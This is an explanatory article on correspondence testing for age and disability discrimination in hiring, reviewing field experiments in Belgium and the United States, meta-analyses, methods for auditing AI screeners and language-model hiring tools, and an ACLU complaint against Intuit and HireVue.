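# Correspondence testing of AI hiring and content-ranking systems for age and disability discrimination

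## What a correspondence test is and what an AI screener does

Correspondence testing measures discrimination in hiring. Researchers write applications from fictitious people, send them to real vacancies and record which ones get an answer. The applications match in everything that should matter for the job but differ in one signal of a characteristic such as age, disability or ethnic origin. A positive response, usually an invitation to an interview, counts as a callback. Sociologists and economists developed the method to study employers. Employers now use software for some of the initial screening, and researchers have begun to test that software with matched applications too.

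### One pair of applications

Suppose a restaurant advertises for a waiter and receives two applications within a day of each other. The candidates have the same schooling, and both have waited tables before and written a competent letter. One is 31 and the other is 46. The restaurant can invite both for an interview, neither, only the younger or only the older.

If an employer treats the two candidates alike, the pair carries little information about age discrimination. An employer that calls neither may simply have filled the job before anyone read the applications. The evidence comes from pairs in which only one candidate hears back. In an invented example with 400 vacancies, 40 employers call both candidates, 280 call neither, 60 call only the younger and 20 call only the older. The callback rate is then 25% for younger candidates and 15% for older ones. That is a gap of 10 percentage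 points, or 40% fewer callbacks for older candidates. Published results use both forms, so it helps to check which one a given number is.

A single pair of applications provides almost no evidence of discrimination. The two letters must differ in wording so the employer won't notice the experiment, and the manager may simply have preferred one letter. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, describe the usual remedy, which is to write two standard letters and alternate them so that each goes out equally often under each age. Any advantage in the wording then benefits both groups equally. Some experimenters instead send each employer one application, with the age drawn at random. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, notes that this lowers the risk of an employer spotting the experiment, though pairs can have statistical advantages.

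The ages in the example come from an experiment in which Ahmed and co-authors applied for jobs as equally qualified candidates aged 31 and 46. *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes* (2017) reports that the younger candidates received over three times as many responses from employers hiring restaurant workers and over four times as many from those hiring sales assistants.

Researchers invent applicants for correspondence tests, rather than rely on employers' records of who applied and who was hired, because the older applicants in those records differ from the younger ones in more than age. They have different qualifications and salary expectations, and they apply for different jobs. Economists long tried to account for such differences by regression, mostly on wages. They estimated how much of the gap between two groups education and experience could explain, and attributed the remainder to discrimination.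 Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, point out that the remainder also includes the effects of everything missing from the data, such as motivation or a good professional network. The results can also depend on which data are used. Riach and Rich cite work by Kim, whose estimates of wage discrimination against black women in the United States conflicted depending on whether they were based on household or census data. Asking employers directly is no better, since few will admit to breaking the law.

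In a correspondence test, the researcher randomly assigns the older age to one of the applications, so age has no systematic connection with anything else about the candidate or the vacancy. If the older applications draw fewer callbacks, by more than chance would produce, the age signal caused the difference. That effect includes whatever employers infer from the age. Age is harder to isolate than a name because a 46-year-old has had fifteen more years than a 31-year-old, and the application has to account for them somehow.

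### From actors to letters to algorithms

The earliest experiments sent people to apply in person. In the 1960s the British sociologist W. W. Daniel tested for racial discrimination in England by sending matched pairs of actors to look for jobs and housing. Researchers call this an in-person audit (in Britain, often a situation test). Its weakness is that no two people behave identically in an interview, however well coached, and a tester who expects discrimination may unconsciously bring it about. Robin Ward, another British sociologist, made that objection in 1969. The same year, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with letters. A researcher can control every word of a letter and publish it afterwards for others to inspect. But a test by letter covers only the first decision, whether to invite the applicant to an interview.

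Economists took up the technique in the 1980s. It became much more common after a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who varied the names on résumés to signal race, and online applications later made the work much easier. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which travel agents across the United States used. Agents noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Sandvig and colleagues argued that most harmful patterns would be less obvious to users than SABRE's bias, because one odd result can have many causes and only a systematic comparison over many queries can distinguish a pattern from an accident.

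They also saw that an audit of an algorithm has a different target from the housing audits of the 1970s. Those audits tested many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and no individual landlord mattered much to the result. An audit of an algorithm usually tests one system. The result is weak evidence about other systems, but it can matter a great deal if thousands of employers use the one tested.

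### How large the penalties are among employers

Lippens and colleagues pooled 306 correspondence experiments from 169 studies that appeared between 2005 and 2020, covering more than 900,000 fictitious applications. Nearly half of the experiments tested race and national origin, while only 19 tested age and 13 tested disability. The pooled penalties were smaller in the revised paper, which the *European Economic Review* published in 2023, than in the earlier version. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* gives the later figures, which are in the last column.

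| Ground | Experiments (2021 version) | Fewer callbacks (2021 version) | 95% confidence interval | Fewer callbacks (2023 article) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 13 | 44% | 10–65% | 41% |
| Older age | 17 | 42% | 33–50% | 34% |
| Race and national origin | 143 | 34% | 30–37% | 29% |

(Two of the 19 age experiments looked for discrimination against younger applicants. With those included, the 2021 penalty for age is 40%.)

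In both versions, disability and older age carry a larger penalty than ethnicity. The age result is more reliable than the disability result. Both rest on few experiments, but the age estimate has a much narrower confidence interval, and the penalty appears in both Europe and the United States. Older applicants received about half as many callbacks as younger ones in Europe and about 31% fewer in the United States, although the "older" applicants in the American experiments were generally older (50 to 66, against 37 to 56 in Europe). Individual experiments still vary widely. Based on the 2021 estimates, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from two-thirds fewer callbacks for older applicants to no penalty.

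The estimate for disability is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from a small penalty to a very large one, and three experiments that ended before 2011 shift the average considerably. The ten later experiments alone show 31% fewer callbacks, about the same as the 33% for race and national origin over the same years. So there is good evidence that employers penalise disclosed disability, but rather weak evidence that they penalise it more than any other characteristic. Other reviews are consistent with this. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter and Chatzitheochari, 2025) reviewed 69 experimental studies going back to 1972 and found significant differences in callback rates, though the effects varied between studies.

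Part of the disability penalty could also reflect a legitimate judgement about the work, according to IZA World of Labor. Experimenters try to choose jobs that the disability would not affect, but an advertisement may leave out a requirement that it would. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) provides later, indirect evidence on this question. It compared hiring with rental housing across 2,928 estimated effects and found no significant difference between the two markets in the penalty for disability. Landlords have no job performance to assess, so it would be a little surprising if performance explained the whole penalty in hiring. However, landlords may have other concerns, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two penalties are equal.

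### What an AI screener does with an application

An AI screener is software, sometimes quite simple, that scores, ranks, filters or rejects applicants. It works in the same stage of hiring that a correspondence test covers, between the arrival of the application and the invitation to interview.

Screening starts with fixed rules, often in the application form. Candidates answer questions such as whether they have a driving licence or the right to work in the country, and a disqualifying answer ends the application before anyone reads the résumé. These rules are not learned from data, but they can still substantially disadvantage older or disabled candidates, for example by rejecting everyone with a long gap in employment.

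The next step is matching software, which compares the résumé with the job description and scores how well they fit. Simple versions count shared keywords. More elaborate ones turn both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measure the distance between them. The recruiter sees the candidates sorted by score, so someone ranked 180th may never hear back, even though neither the software nor the recruiter rejected them.

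A language model can do the same job from written instructions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues give the full instructions from one such experiment, which used applications for teaching posts in a school district, in the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. The model received the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the candidate's recorded interview answers. It had to write a paragraph on strengths and weaknesses, rate professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and finish with a score from 1 ("Definitely would not hire") to 5 ("Definitely would hire"). The researchers changed names, pronouns and titles to signal race and gender, and ran the materials through eleven models that were current in July 2024. Here the model assessed candidates after a recorded interview, but it could also screen résumés alone before a recruiter reads them.

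The form of the model's answer determines what counts as a callback. If the model answers yes or no, the four outcomes of the restaurant example still apply. A rating becomes a callback only once somebody has chosen a cut-off, and that choice affects the result. Gaebler and colleagues found that differences in average score amounted to a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest disparities at the strictest cut-offs. Rankings differ most from the original design, because a model asked to pick the better of two matched candidates cannot choose both or neither. Its choice may then depend only on which candidate the prompt listed first, a distortion known as a position effect.

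Developers first train a language model solely to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions, and it may pick up whatever associations between age and competence the text contains. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and observes certain norms, often including norms about discrimination. An employer who uses a commercial assistant gets the product of both stages, so a callback gap could come from either one. Post-training might also shrink or reverse a gap left by the first stage.

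### Two kinds of discrimination in law

Lawyers, particularly in the United States, distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a screener marks down the 46-year-old waiter but would have passed the same application from a 31-year-old. Disparate impact arises when a rule or tool looks neutral but screens out a protected group at a higher rate without adequate justification. The rule about employment gaps may be an example, because it doesn't mention disability but people who have been seriously ill are more likely to have gaps.

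Correspondence tests are designed to detect disparate treatment and are poor at detecting disparate impact. To isolate the effect of the age or disability signal, the researcher gives both candidates the same work history, employment gaps and qualifications. A neutral-looking rule disadvantages a group through differences in these features, so it treats the matched candidates alike. A screener could therefore show no callback gap in a correspondence test and still reject most of the disabled people who actually apply.

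Gaebler and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, on the real applicants. They compared the share of each group that would pass at each cut-off and applied the "four-fifths" rule. Under this US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. Almost all the models could have triggered that warning at some cut-off. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one of the models, GPT-3.5, after removing names, pronouns and other obvious indicators of race and gender, the ratios changed relatively little. Unequal pass rates do not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. But in GPT-3.5 they came mostly from the rest of the application, which a correspondence test holds constant.

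## How field experiments signal age, and the problem of the extra years

An experimenter can change the name on a résumé without changing anything else, but making the applicant older adds years to their career. The experimenter can fill those years with work, leave a gap, or shorten the career history to omit them. Employers may respond to this choice as well as to the applicant's age. Baert, Norga and colleagues (2015), in *Getting Grey Hairs in the Labour Market*, call this the "Difference in Post-Educational Years Problem" (here, the extra-years problem).

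An application can easily reveal a candidate's age. Baert and colleagues, who applied for jobs in Belgium, gave each candidate a date of birth. In the United States, Neumark, Burn and Button (2015), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, used the year of high-school graduation. Of the more than 25,000 real résumés they had downloaded from a job-search website, 56% gave a graduation year, so employers would not find one unusual. They also chose first names that were common when each candidate was born. These names make candidates more believable but also signal age, as do the dates of early jobs.

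### One clerk, written three ways

Suppose a Flemish company advertises for an administrative clerk in 2015. Two people apply, one aged 38 and the other 50. Both left school at 18 and went straight into clerical work, and both have held their current clerical job since 2006. In Baert and colleagues' design, the older candidate's career can take three forms.

| Candidate | First years after school | Extra twelve years | Since 2006 | Years as a clerk |
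|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 | Clerk, 1995–2006 | None | Clerk | 20 |
| Aged 50, relevant work | Clerk, 1983–1994 | Same clerical job, 1994–2006 | Clerk | 32 |
| Aged 50, unrelated work | Clerk, 1983–1994 | Maintenance worker, 1994–2006 | Clerk | 20 |
| Aged 50, inactivity | Clerk, 1983–1994 | At home with children, 1994–2006 | Clerk | 20 |

If relevant work fills the extra years, the older candidate has twelve more years of useful experience, which may help, although the employer might also expect a higher salary demand. If unrelated work fills them, the two candidates have equal experience as clerks, but the employer may wonder why the older one spent over a decade in maintenance. A long period at home may raise doubts about commitment to paid work. A callback gap in any one version therefore measures the combined effect of age and a particular work history. Writing the résumés more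 carefully would not solve this, because no 50-year-old could have the same career as a 38-year-old and differ only in age.

The remaining option is to list only the last ten years for both candidates. Their résumés then match except for the age signal. But the employer still knows that the older candidate did something before 2005, and has to guess what it was.

### What earlier experiments did with the years

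Baert and colleagues reviewed ten earlier experiments from Australia, England, France, Spain, Sweden and the United States. All ten found that employers preferred the younger candidates, but the experimenters accounted for the older candidates' extra years in different ways. In the Swedish experiment with 31- and 46-year-olds, the older men had spent those years in the military. Some Australian and American experimenters presented older women as having stayed at home to raise children. Riach and Rich gave their older candidates in England, France and Spain more years of relevant work, reasoning that real older applicants have more experience.

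In an American experiment published in 2008, the economist Joanna Lahey applied for entry-level jobs as women aged 35 to 62 and listed only the last ten years of work for all of them. The younger women (35 or 45) received about 1.4 times as many interview invitations as the older ones (50, 55 or 62). Lahey had consulted three human resources professionals, who called ten-year histories the "gold standard". However, ten Belgian human resources managers told Baert and colleagues that résumés there usually list every previous job. Neumark and colleagues also found no sign in their American résumés that older applicants stopped at ten years, since reported experience rose roughly in line with age. Employers may therefore have found a ten-year history more unusual from a 62-year-old than from a 35-year-old.

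These experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show how much the history matters. The two largest gaps, at about three and a half callbacks to one, came from Riach and Rich's French and Spanish experiments. Their older candidates had more relevant experience, which ought to have favoured them. But they were also 57, competing against 27-year-olds, and were applying to wait tables, a job in which older candidates tend to do badly. An experimenter has to vary the history within a single experiment to measure its effect.

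### The Belgian experiment

Between December 2014 and May 2015, Baert and colleagues sent two applications to each of 576 vacancies chosen from the database of the public employment agency in Flanders. Three of the occupations required secondary education (production operator, administrative clerk and waiter) and three required a bachelor's degree (laboratory analyst, management assistant and sales representative). The candidates were 38, 44 or 50 years old, and the two in each pair were the same sex and either six or twelve years apart in age.

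The researchers randomly chose which of the two résumé templates in each pair carried the older age. They also randomly rotated the older candidate's history across pairs, so that relevant work, unrelated work and inactivity each appeared in 192 pairs. Unrelated work meant a maintenance job for the less educated candidates and a teaching job for the graduates. Inactivity meant looking after children.

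The age range was deliberately narrow. If the younger women had been under 38, employers might have avoided them for fear of maternity leave, which could have hidden discrimination against the older ones. Employers might also have avoided candidates much older than 50 because they were close to retirement. So the experiment covers middle age and provides no evidence about people in their sixties.

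Overall, employers invited 8.0% of the younger candidates to an interview and 4.9% of the older ones. The result depended heavily on the older candidate's history:

| Older candidate's extra years | Invitations, younger | Invitations, older | Difference for older candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant work | 9 (4.7%) | 11 (5.7%) | Not significant |
| Unrelated work | 20 (10.4%) | 7 (3.6%) | 65.0% fewer |
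| Inactivity | 17 (8.9%) | 10 (5.2%) | 41.2% fewer |

The penalty with unrelated work is statistically clear, but the penalty with inactivity is significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual 5% standard. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that employers mind unrelated work more than inactivity.

Older candidates with relevant work had six or twelve more years of experience in the occupation than their younger competitors but did no better. An employer who valued experience and did not care about age should have preferred them. The result therefore does not show that employers ignored age. Baert and colleagues conclude that older candidates had to make up for their age with additional experience.

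The numbers of invitations are very small. The younger candidates' applications followed the same design in all three groups, yet their invitations ranged from 9 to 20, while the older candidates' ranged from 7 to 11. Chance differences in the vacancies sampled cannot create an age gap by themselves, because both members of a pair apply to the same employer. But the gap varies across the three histories more because of the younger candidates' results than the older candidates', which is a reason to want a larger experiment.

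The researchers could not distinguish any difference in the penalty from chance when they compared men with women, or pairs of applicants six years apart in age with pairs twelve years apart. They found weak evidence of a larger penalty among waiters and sales representatives.

### The American experiment

Neumark and colleagues used a much larger sample and argue that candidates should have experience that is realistic for their age. In the usual correspondence test, both candidates have the same amount of experience, which in practice is limited to what a young person can have. The researchers object that this makes the older candidate look less qualified than the older applicants employers normally see, so what looks like age discrimination may only be a reaction to limited experience.

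They also give a legal reason. Under the US Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a rejection by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, and unusually little experience would probably qualify. Realistic experience could instead make the experiment understate discrimination. If the older people who apply for these jobs mostly have patchy careers, an invented candidate with forty years of steady work is unusually strong. The downloaded résumés ease this concern somewhat, since average experience kept rising with age.

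The researchers tested both approaches. In 2014 they sent 40,223 applications to more than 13,000 job ads in twelve American cities, usually three to each. One application came from someone aged 29 to 31, and the other two from people aged 49 to 51 or 64 to 66. Women applied for administrative jobs, men for security and janitorial jobs, and both for retail sales jobs.

Some of the older candidates listed only as much experience as the young one, as in Lahey's design. Others listed a continuous career, which for the oldest went back to about 1970. A third group had "bridge jobs", the less demanding jobs that many people take between their main career and retirement. These candidates had risen to more responsible positions before stepping down, either some years earlier or by applying for this job. This tested whether employers penalize older applicants for seeming never to have been promoted.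 Candidates for janitor jobs had no bridge jobs.

Callback rates fell with age in every occupation, though not always between the first two age groups:

| Job and sex of applicants | Aged 29–31 | Aged 49–51 | Aged 64–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, women | 14.4% | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Retail sales, women | 28.7% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Retail sales, men | 20.9% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Security, men | 24.3% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
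| Janitor, men | 32.1% | 33.5% | 25.9% |
| All applications | 18.7% | 15.4% | 12.2% |

Across all jobs, the middle group received about 18% fewer callbacks than the youngest, and the oldest group about 35% fewer. At that rate, a 65-year-old has to send roughly three applications to get as many callbacks as a 30-year-old gets from two.

The evidence is stronger for women than for men, but the table alone makes this difference look better established than it is. Most of the women applied for administrative jobs, where the penalty was largest and no men applied. In retail sales, which allows a direct comparison, the oldest women received 36% fewer callbacks than the youngest women, and the oldest men received 30% fewer than the youngest men. A statistical correction for unobserved differences between applicants makes the difference between the sexes clearer, because it leaves the evidence for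 women intact but weakens most of the evidence for men.

Surprisingly, neither listing a full career nor having once held a better job noticeably helped candidates. The estimated penalty in all four versions of the career was between 5.4 and 6.2 percentage points for the oldest candidates and between 2.7 and 3.5 points for the middle group.

Janitors were the exception. Those aged 64 to 66 who listed only recent experience had a callback rate 9.4 percentage points below that of the young candidates. When their résumés listed a full career, the gap was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. An experimenter who tested only janitors with equal experience would have reported severe discrimination that largely disappears with a more typical résumé.

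These findings can be reconciled with the Belgian ones. When Neumark and colleagues equalised experience, they left the earlier years off the résumé, so no older candidate reported spending twelve years in an unrelated job or out of work, which Flemish employers seem to have disliked. The American jobs also required little skill, so the researchers suspect that experience beyond the first ten years or so adds little to what an applicant can do. The oldest American candidates were also about 35 years older than their competitors, compared with a maximum of twelve years in Flanders, and with such a wide gap the details of a career may not matter very much.

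### A second experiment in Flanders

*Nothing Really Matters* (Dalle, Lippens and Baert, 2023) reports a later experiment that checks the Belgian result more directly. Between February 2020 and May 2021, the experiment used the same three histories in applications to 712 Flemish vacancies in 75 occupations. It added candidates aged 56 but kept the members of each pair six or twelve years apart. It counted both invitations and requests for more information as positive responses, so the closest comparison is with the first experiment's broader measure, which counted any positive reaction.

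| Older candidate's extra years | Fewer positive responses, 2014–15 | Fewer positive responses, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant work | 8% (not significant) | 19% |
| Unrelated work | 45% | 15% (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Inactivity | 26% (significant only at the 10% level) | 16% |
| All | 28% | 17% |

Older candidates fared worse in both experiments, but the pattern by work history did not reappear in the second, where additional relevant experience did not protect them. Dalle and colleagues acknowledge this contrast with the earlier result.

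The results may differ because the second experiment included more occupations and ran mostly during the pandemic, or because the first rested on few responses. The candidates' ages may also matter. In the later experiment, the 56-year-olds received 28% fewer positive responses than their younger competitors, while the gaps for those aged 44 and 50 were small enough to be chance. Relevant experience may compensate for being 50 but not for being 56. The published results do not break down the histories by age, so they cannot show whether this is true.

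The second experiment mainly aimed to find out which employers discriminate. Dalle and colleagues linked each vacancy to data on its occupation, organisation and sector, and tested 26 characteristics in one model. These included the sex of the person handling applications, contract type, stereotyped language in the advertisement, the amount of customer contact, organisation size and trade union strength in the sector. None of the 26 had a statistically supported effect on the age gap.

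It would be easy to read too much into the difference between male and female decision-makers. Older candidates received 31% fewer positive responses when a man handled the applications and 10% fewer when a woman did. With this many comparisons, some large differences will arise by chance, and the evidence for this one was weak even before the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons (p = 0.066 before, 0.13 after).

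Dalle and colleagues infer that the same mechanisms operate across all kinds of employers, and that policy therefore gains nothing by targeting particular ones. This goes further than the data allow, because many of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out substantial differences between employers. The estimate for non-profit organisations, for example, is compatible with a much larger age penalty than at other employers and also with no penalty at all.

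### What recruiters infer from age

A correspondence test shows what employers do but not why. Economists usually consider two explanations. In taste-based discrimination, employers dislike dealing with older people, or expect that their staff or customers will. In statistical discrimination, they judge an applicant by what they believe about the age group, for example that older people are slow to learn. US law prohibits both, though the remedies may differ because better information about an applicant can correct a belief but will not remove a dislike.

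Baert and colleagues interpret their 2015 results mainly as evidence of statistical discrimination. If employers simply disliked older people, a candidate's history should not have affected the penalty. Expected salary demands do not explain the results well either, because employers would expect the highest demands from the candidates with the most relevant experience, who faced no penalty. This argument is weaker if the differences between histories do not replicate.

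In *What Does a Job Candidate’s Age Signal to Employers?*, Van Borm, Burn and Baert (2019) used a vignette experiment, in which participants know they are in a study and assess short descriptions of invented people. The 400 participants all had hiring experience, and about 90% were from the United States. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each assessed five candidates for one of eight jobs. The candidates were between 32 and 63 years old and also varied in sex, commuting distance, experience in the occupation and leisure activities. Participants rated how likely they were to invite each candidate and responded to 15 statements about the candidate's abilities, attitudes and appeal as a colleague.

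Higher age lowered the ratings on most of the 15 statements. Perceived physical ability fell most, followed by trainability, flexibility and technological skill. Lower perceived technological skill accounted for about 18% of the effect of age on the interview rating, lower trainability for 12% and lower flexibility for 11%. Physical ability did not contribute significantly, despite having the largest drop. There was also little sign that reluctance to work with older people played a part. All 15 statements together accounted for about 65% of the effect.

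These perceptions explain the invitations only in a limited sense. The researchers assigned ages at random, so age caused the lower ratings for skill and flexibility. But they could not assign the perceptions at random, and a participant who had already decided against a candidate for some other reason may then have rated that candidate as less flexible. Van Borm and colleagues therefore describe the link between perceptions and invitations as an association.

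The extra-years problem arises in this experiment too. A description might give a 60-year-old about five years' experience in the occupation and leave out the decades before. Van Borm and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed many years of irrelevant work and rated the candidate's experience lower as a result. If so, some of the measured effect of age could be a reaction to that assumed work history.

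The American field experiment offers some support for the finding on technology. Neumark and colleagues added computer skills to a random selection of administrative résumés, and this narrowed the estimated gap between the oldest and youngest candidates by about 3 percentage points, from 9. Doubts about computer skills can therefore explain only part of the gap.

Neumark and colleagues also question whether employers have good reason to worry that older recruits will soon leave. In early 2015, American workers aged 55 to 64 left their employers at about half the rate of those aged 25 to 34. Among newly hired workers, the two groups were equally likely to be out of work within a year. Neumark and colleagues found little support for this and several other beliefs about older workers, so they consider dislike a more likely cause of discrimination than many economists do. Van Borm and colleagues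 favour beliefs as the explanation. Neither case is conclusive, because participants in a study may be reluctant to admit that they would not enjoy working with someone of 60, and Neumark and colleagues reach their view largely by eliminating alternatives, even though employers can act on false beliefs.

### Stating the history along with the gap

A study that reports an age gap should always state the career history on its résumés, because nobody can know in advance whether a different history would change the result. The history made little difference for American office and shop workers, but the Flemish results from 2015 and the American results for janitors would have looked very different with another résumé.

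Applicants aged 44 or 50 received 41% fewer invitations than applicants six or twelve years younger. The older applicants had spent the extra years at home with children and had the same amount of relevant experience as the younger ones, and the finding is incomplete without these details. Anyone who tests an AI screener for age discrimination also has to decide how the older applicants spent the extra years, and the software may well count years of experience directly in its score. Running the test with at least two histories, one with equal experience and one with a full career, shows how far the gap depends on that choice.

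## How a disability is signalled, and the barriers a written application cannot carry

Most résumés reveal an applicant's age, even if the applicant would prefer to hide it. But applicants do not have to mention a disability, and most would not. To signal one, an experimenter has to add something that few real applicants include, and employers may react to the addition as well as to the disability.

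### What else a disclosure reveals

Suppose two equally qualified accountants apply for a job and one of them uses a wheelchair. The experimenter can reveal this in several places:

| Signal | What else it may tell the employer | What the other application needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the cover letter | The applicant is candid, or may ask for special arrangements | A similar personal remark about something else |
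| Field in the application form | Very little | The same field, answered "no" |
| Membership of a disability organisation | The applicant is an activist, or can organise people | A similar role in another organisation |
| Scholarship or award for disabled people | The applicant has talent | An award of equal standing |
| Employment gap | The applicant has been ill, in prison, raising children or unable to find work | A gap of equal length with another explanation |

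A tester can disclose a disability in the form field without changing anything else in the application. But many employers collect that answer only for equality monitoring and keep it from the people who choose candidates. If those people never see it, the test will find no gap, however prejudiced they are.

Some tests of language models use memberships and awards to signal a disability because they fit easily on a résumé. An award is also an achievement, so if only the disabled applicant has one, it may offset a penalty for the disability. If both applicants have one, the employer may not value the two awards equally. An employment gap is the weakest signal because it doesn't identify a disability. Even when the résumé explains the gap as medical leave, it points to past illness. The gap also leaves the applicant with less experience, which is similar to the problem of extra years in tests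 for age discrimination.

*The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2015) gave all its fictitious accountants volunteer experience at a disability organisation, so that apparent activism would not differ between them. Only the disabled applicants added that they had the condition themselves. Employers might still have suspected that the other volunteers had it too, which would shrink the measured gap between the two groups. The disabled applicants also wrote that their disability would not interfere with the work and offered to answer questions about it. This made the disclosure harder to miss, but it may have raised doubts in some employers who would otherwise have had none.

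The choice of condition matters as much as the choice of signal. A wheelchair user may need a ramp and a deaf employee may need captions, while an autistic employee may need nothing that costs money. Employers may also hold different prejudices about each condition. If they penalised one condition by 40% and another not at all, an experiment with equal numbers of each would find a "disability gap" of 20%, which would be wrong for both groups and would change with the mix of applicants. The pooled penalty of just over 40% that Lippens and colleagues calculated is also an average over whichever conditions experimenters happened to choose.

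### Accountants, programmers and clerks

Between June and August 2013, Ameri and colleagues applied for 6,016 accounting jobs in the United States, sending each employer one application instead of a pair. A third of the applicants disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome (a form of autism) and a third disclosed no disability. Half were recent graduates, and the rest were certified accountants with six years of experience. The researchers chose accounting because neither condition should make anyone worse at it.

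Employers showed some interest in 6.58% of the applicants without a disability and 4.87% of those with one. "Interest" included interview invitations and requests for more documents. The gap of 1.7 percentage points, a relative difference of 26%, is statistically significant and was nearly the same for both disabilities.

The gap in interview invitations alone was 0.28 percentage points (11%), which could easily be due to chance. Only about 2.5% of the applicants without a disability received an invitation, so this result is weak evidence either way. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with an invitation rate for disabled applicants anywhere from 1.1 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

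Surprisingly, the gap in overall interest was larger for the certified accountants (2.6 points) than for the graduates (0.9 points). Ameri and colleagues suggest that employers may read senior candidates' letters more carefully, or see more risk in hiring them. The difference may also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

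Ameri and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, one in France and one in Belgium. A later Rutgers University experiment on software developers and data-entry clerks found no gap.

| Experiment | Disclosed conditions | Difference for disabled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1989 | Paraplegia | 44% fewer positive responses if highly qualified, 69% fewer if moderately qualified |
| Belgium, 768 vacancies | Blindness, deafness or autism | 47% fewer responses |
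| United States, 6,016 accounting vacancies | Spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome | 26% fewer expressions of interest |
| United States, 12,032 software and data-entry vacancies | Spinal cord injury, post-traumatic stress disorder or hearing impairment | No gap found in either occupation |

The two American results are the hardest to reconcile. Both experiments included applicants with a spinal cord injury, so the choice of conditions cannot fully explain the difference. The Rutgers study suggests that technology may level job opportunities in some professions. That is plausible for programmers, but accountants also do most of their work on a computer. Accountants do meet clients, though, and Ameri and colleagues mention that employers may have worried about wheelchair access at clients' offices or about how an autistic accountant would get on with clients. A shortage of programmers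 might also have made employers less choosy, although this explanation is less convincing for data-entry clerks.

The larger experiment probably had enough applications to detect the gap. If employers had responded at the same rates as in accounting, it would have had about a nine in ten chance of detecting a gap of 1.7 points. That chance falls to roughly two in three within either occupation, assuming the vacancies were evenly split.

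Another possibility is that employers never read the disclosure. Both experiments put it in the cover letter, and Ameri and colleagues say they do not know how many employers read theirs. They also note that many companies use software to search applications for keywords. If programmers' cover letters are read less often than accountants', the first experiment would find a gap and the second would not, even if the employers were otherwise identical. Researchers could test this by sending the same letters for both occupations and repeating the disclosure on the résumé for a random half of the applicants. The repetition might look contrived, but it would show how much the gap depends on where the disclosure appears.

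### Does the expected cost explain the penalty?

Ameri and colleagues doubt that employers' wish to avoid paying for workplace changes explains much of the gap in interest between disabled and non-disabled applicants. A wheelchair user may need building work and an applicant with Asperger's syndrome does not, yet employer interest fell by about the same amount for both. The researchers also argue that a ramp costs the same for a graduate as for a senior accountant, so cost should have produced a similar gap for each. This argument is weaker, since the difference between those two gaps may be due to chance.

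In a Belgian experiment, *Wage subsidies and hiring chances for the disabled*, Baert (2016) found that disabled candidates did no better when they disclosed that they were entitled to the Flemish Supporting Subsidy, which pays part of a disabled employee's wages. The subsidy should have helped if employers were mainly worried about cost or low productivity. However, mentioning it also draws more attention to the disability, and some employers may take it as a warning about the candidate's productivity, which could cancel out the benefit.

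The law might also affect the size of the penalty. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies only to employers with at least 15 staff, and in the accounting experiment the gap was largest among private companies below that size. Some of Ameri and colleagues' comparisons within states also suggest that the ADA increases interview invitations for disabled applicants. But small companies differ from large ones in other ways, such as whether they have a personnel department. Comparing companies just below the threshold with those just above it is a better test, and the researchers found no clear change there. The ADA could still have an effect, because companies with 13 or 14 employees may already behave as though it applied to them, but the evidence for one is fairly weak.

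### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

All these experiments end with the employer's first reply. A disabled applicant can receive a positive reply and still face a barrier at the next step. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, alleges that this happened to her at the American software company Intuit.

D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, the last three as a lead supporting about 400 tax associates, and had earned a bonus every year. In spring 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. In June Intuit invited her to a video interview on HireVue's platform, an invitation that a correspondence test would have recorded as a callback.

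The platform plays recorded questions, and the applicant records answers within a time limit. D.K. asked for a human captioner. According to the complaint, Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but the option was missing when she started the interview. She had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August. In September she was advised by email to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

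The complaint also alleges that HireVue's software probably misunderstood D.K.'s answers. It says the platform can transcribe speech automatically and then score the transcript, so transcription errors carry over into the score. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and, on average, got half their words wrong. D.K. had already had a similar problem at Intuit, where software that checked whether staff followed a script marked her down because it did not recognise all her words. She had also warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team about HireVue in 2023.

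HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said the allegations had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

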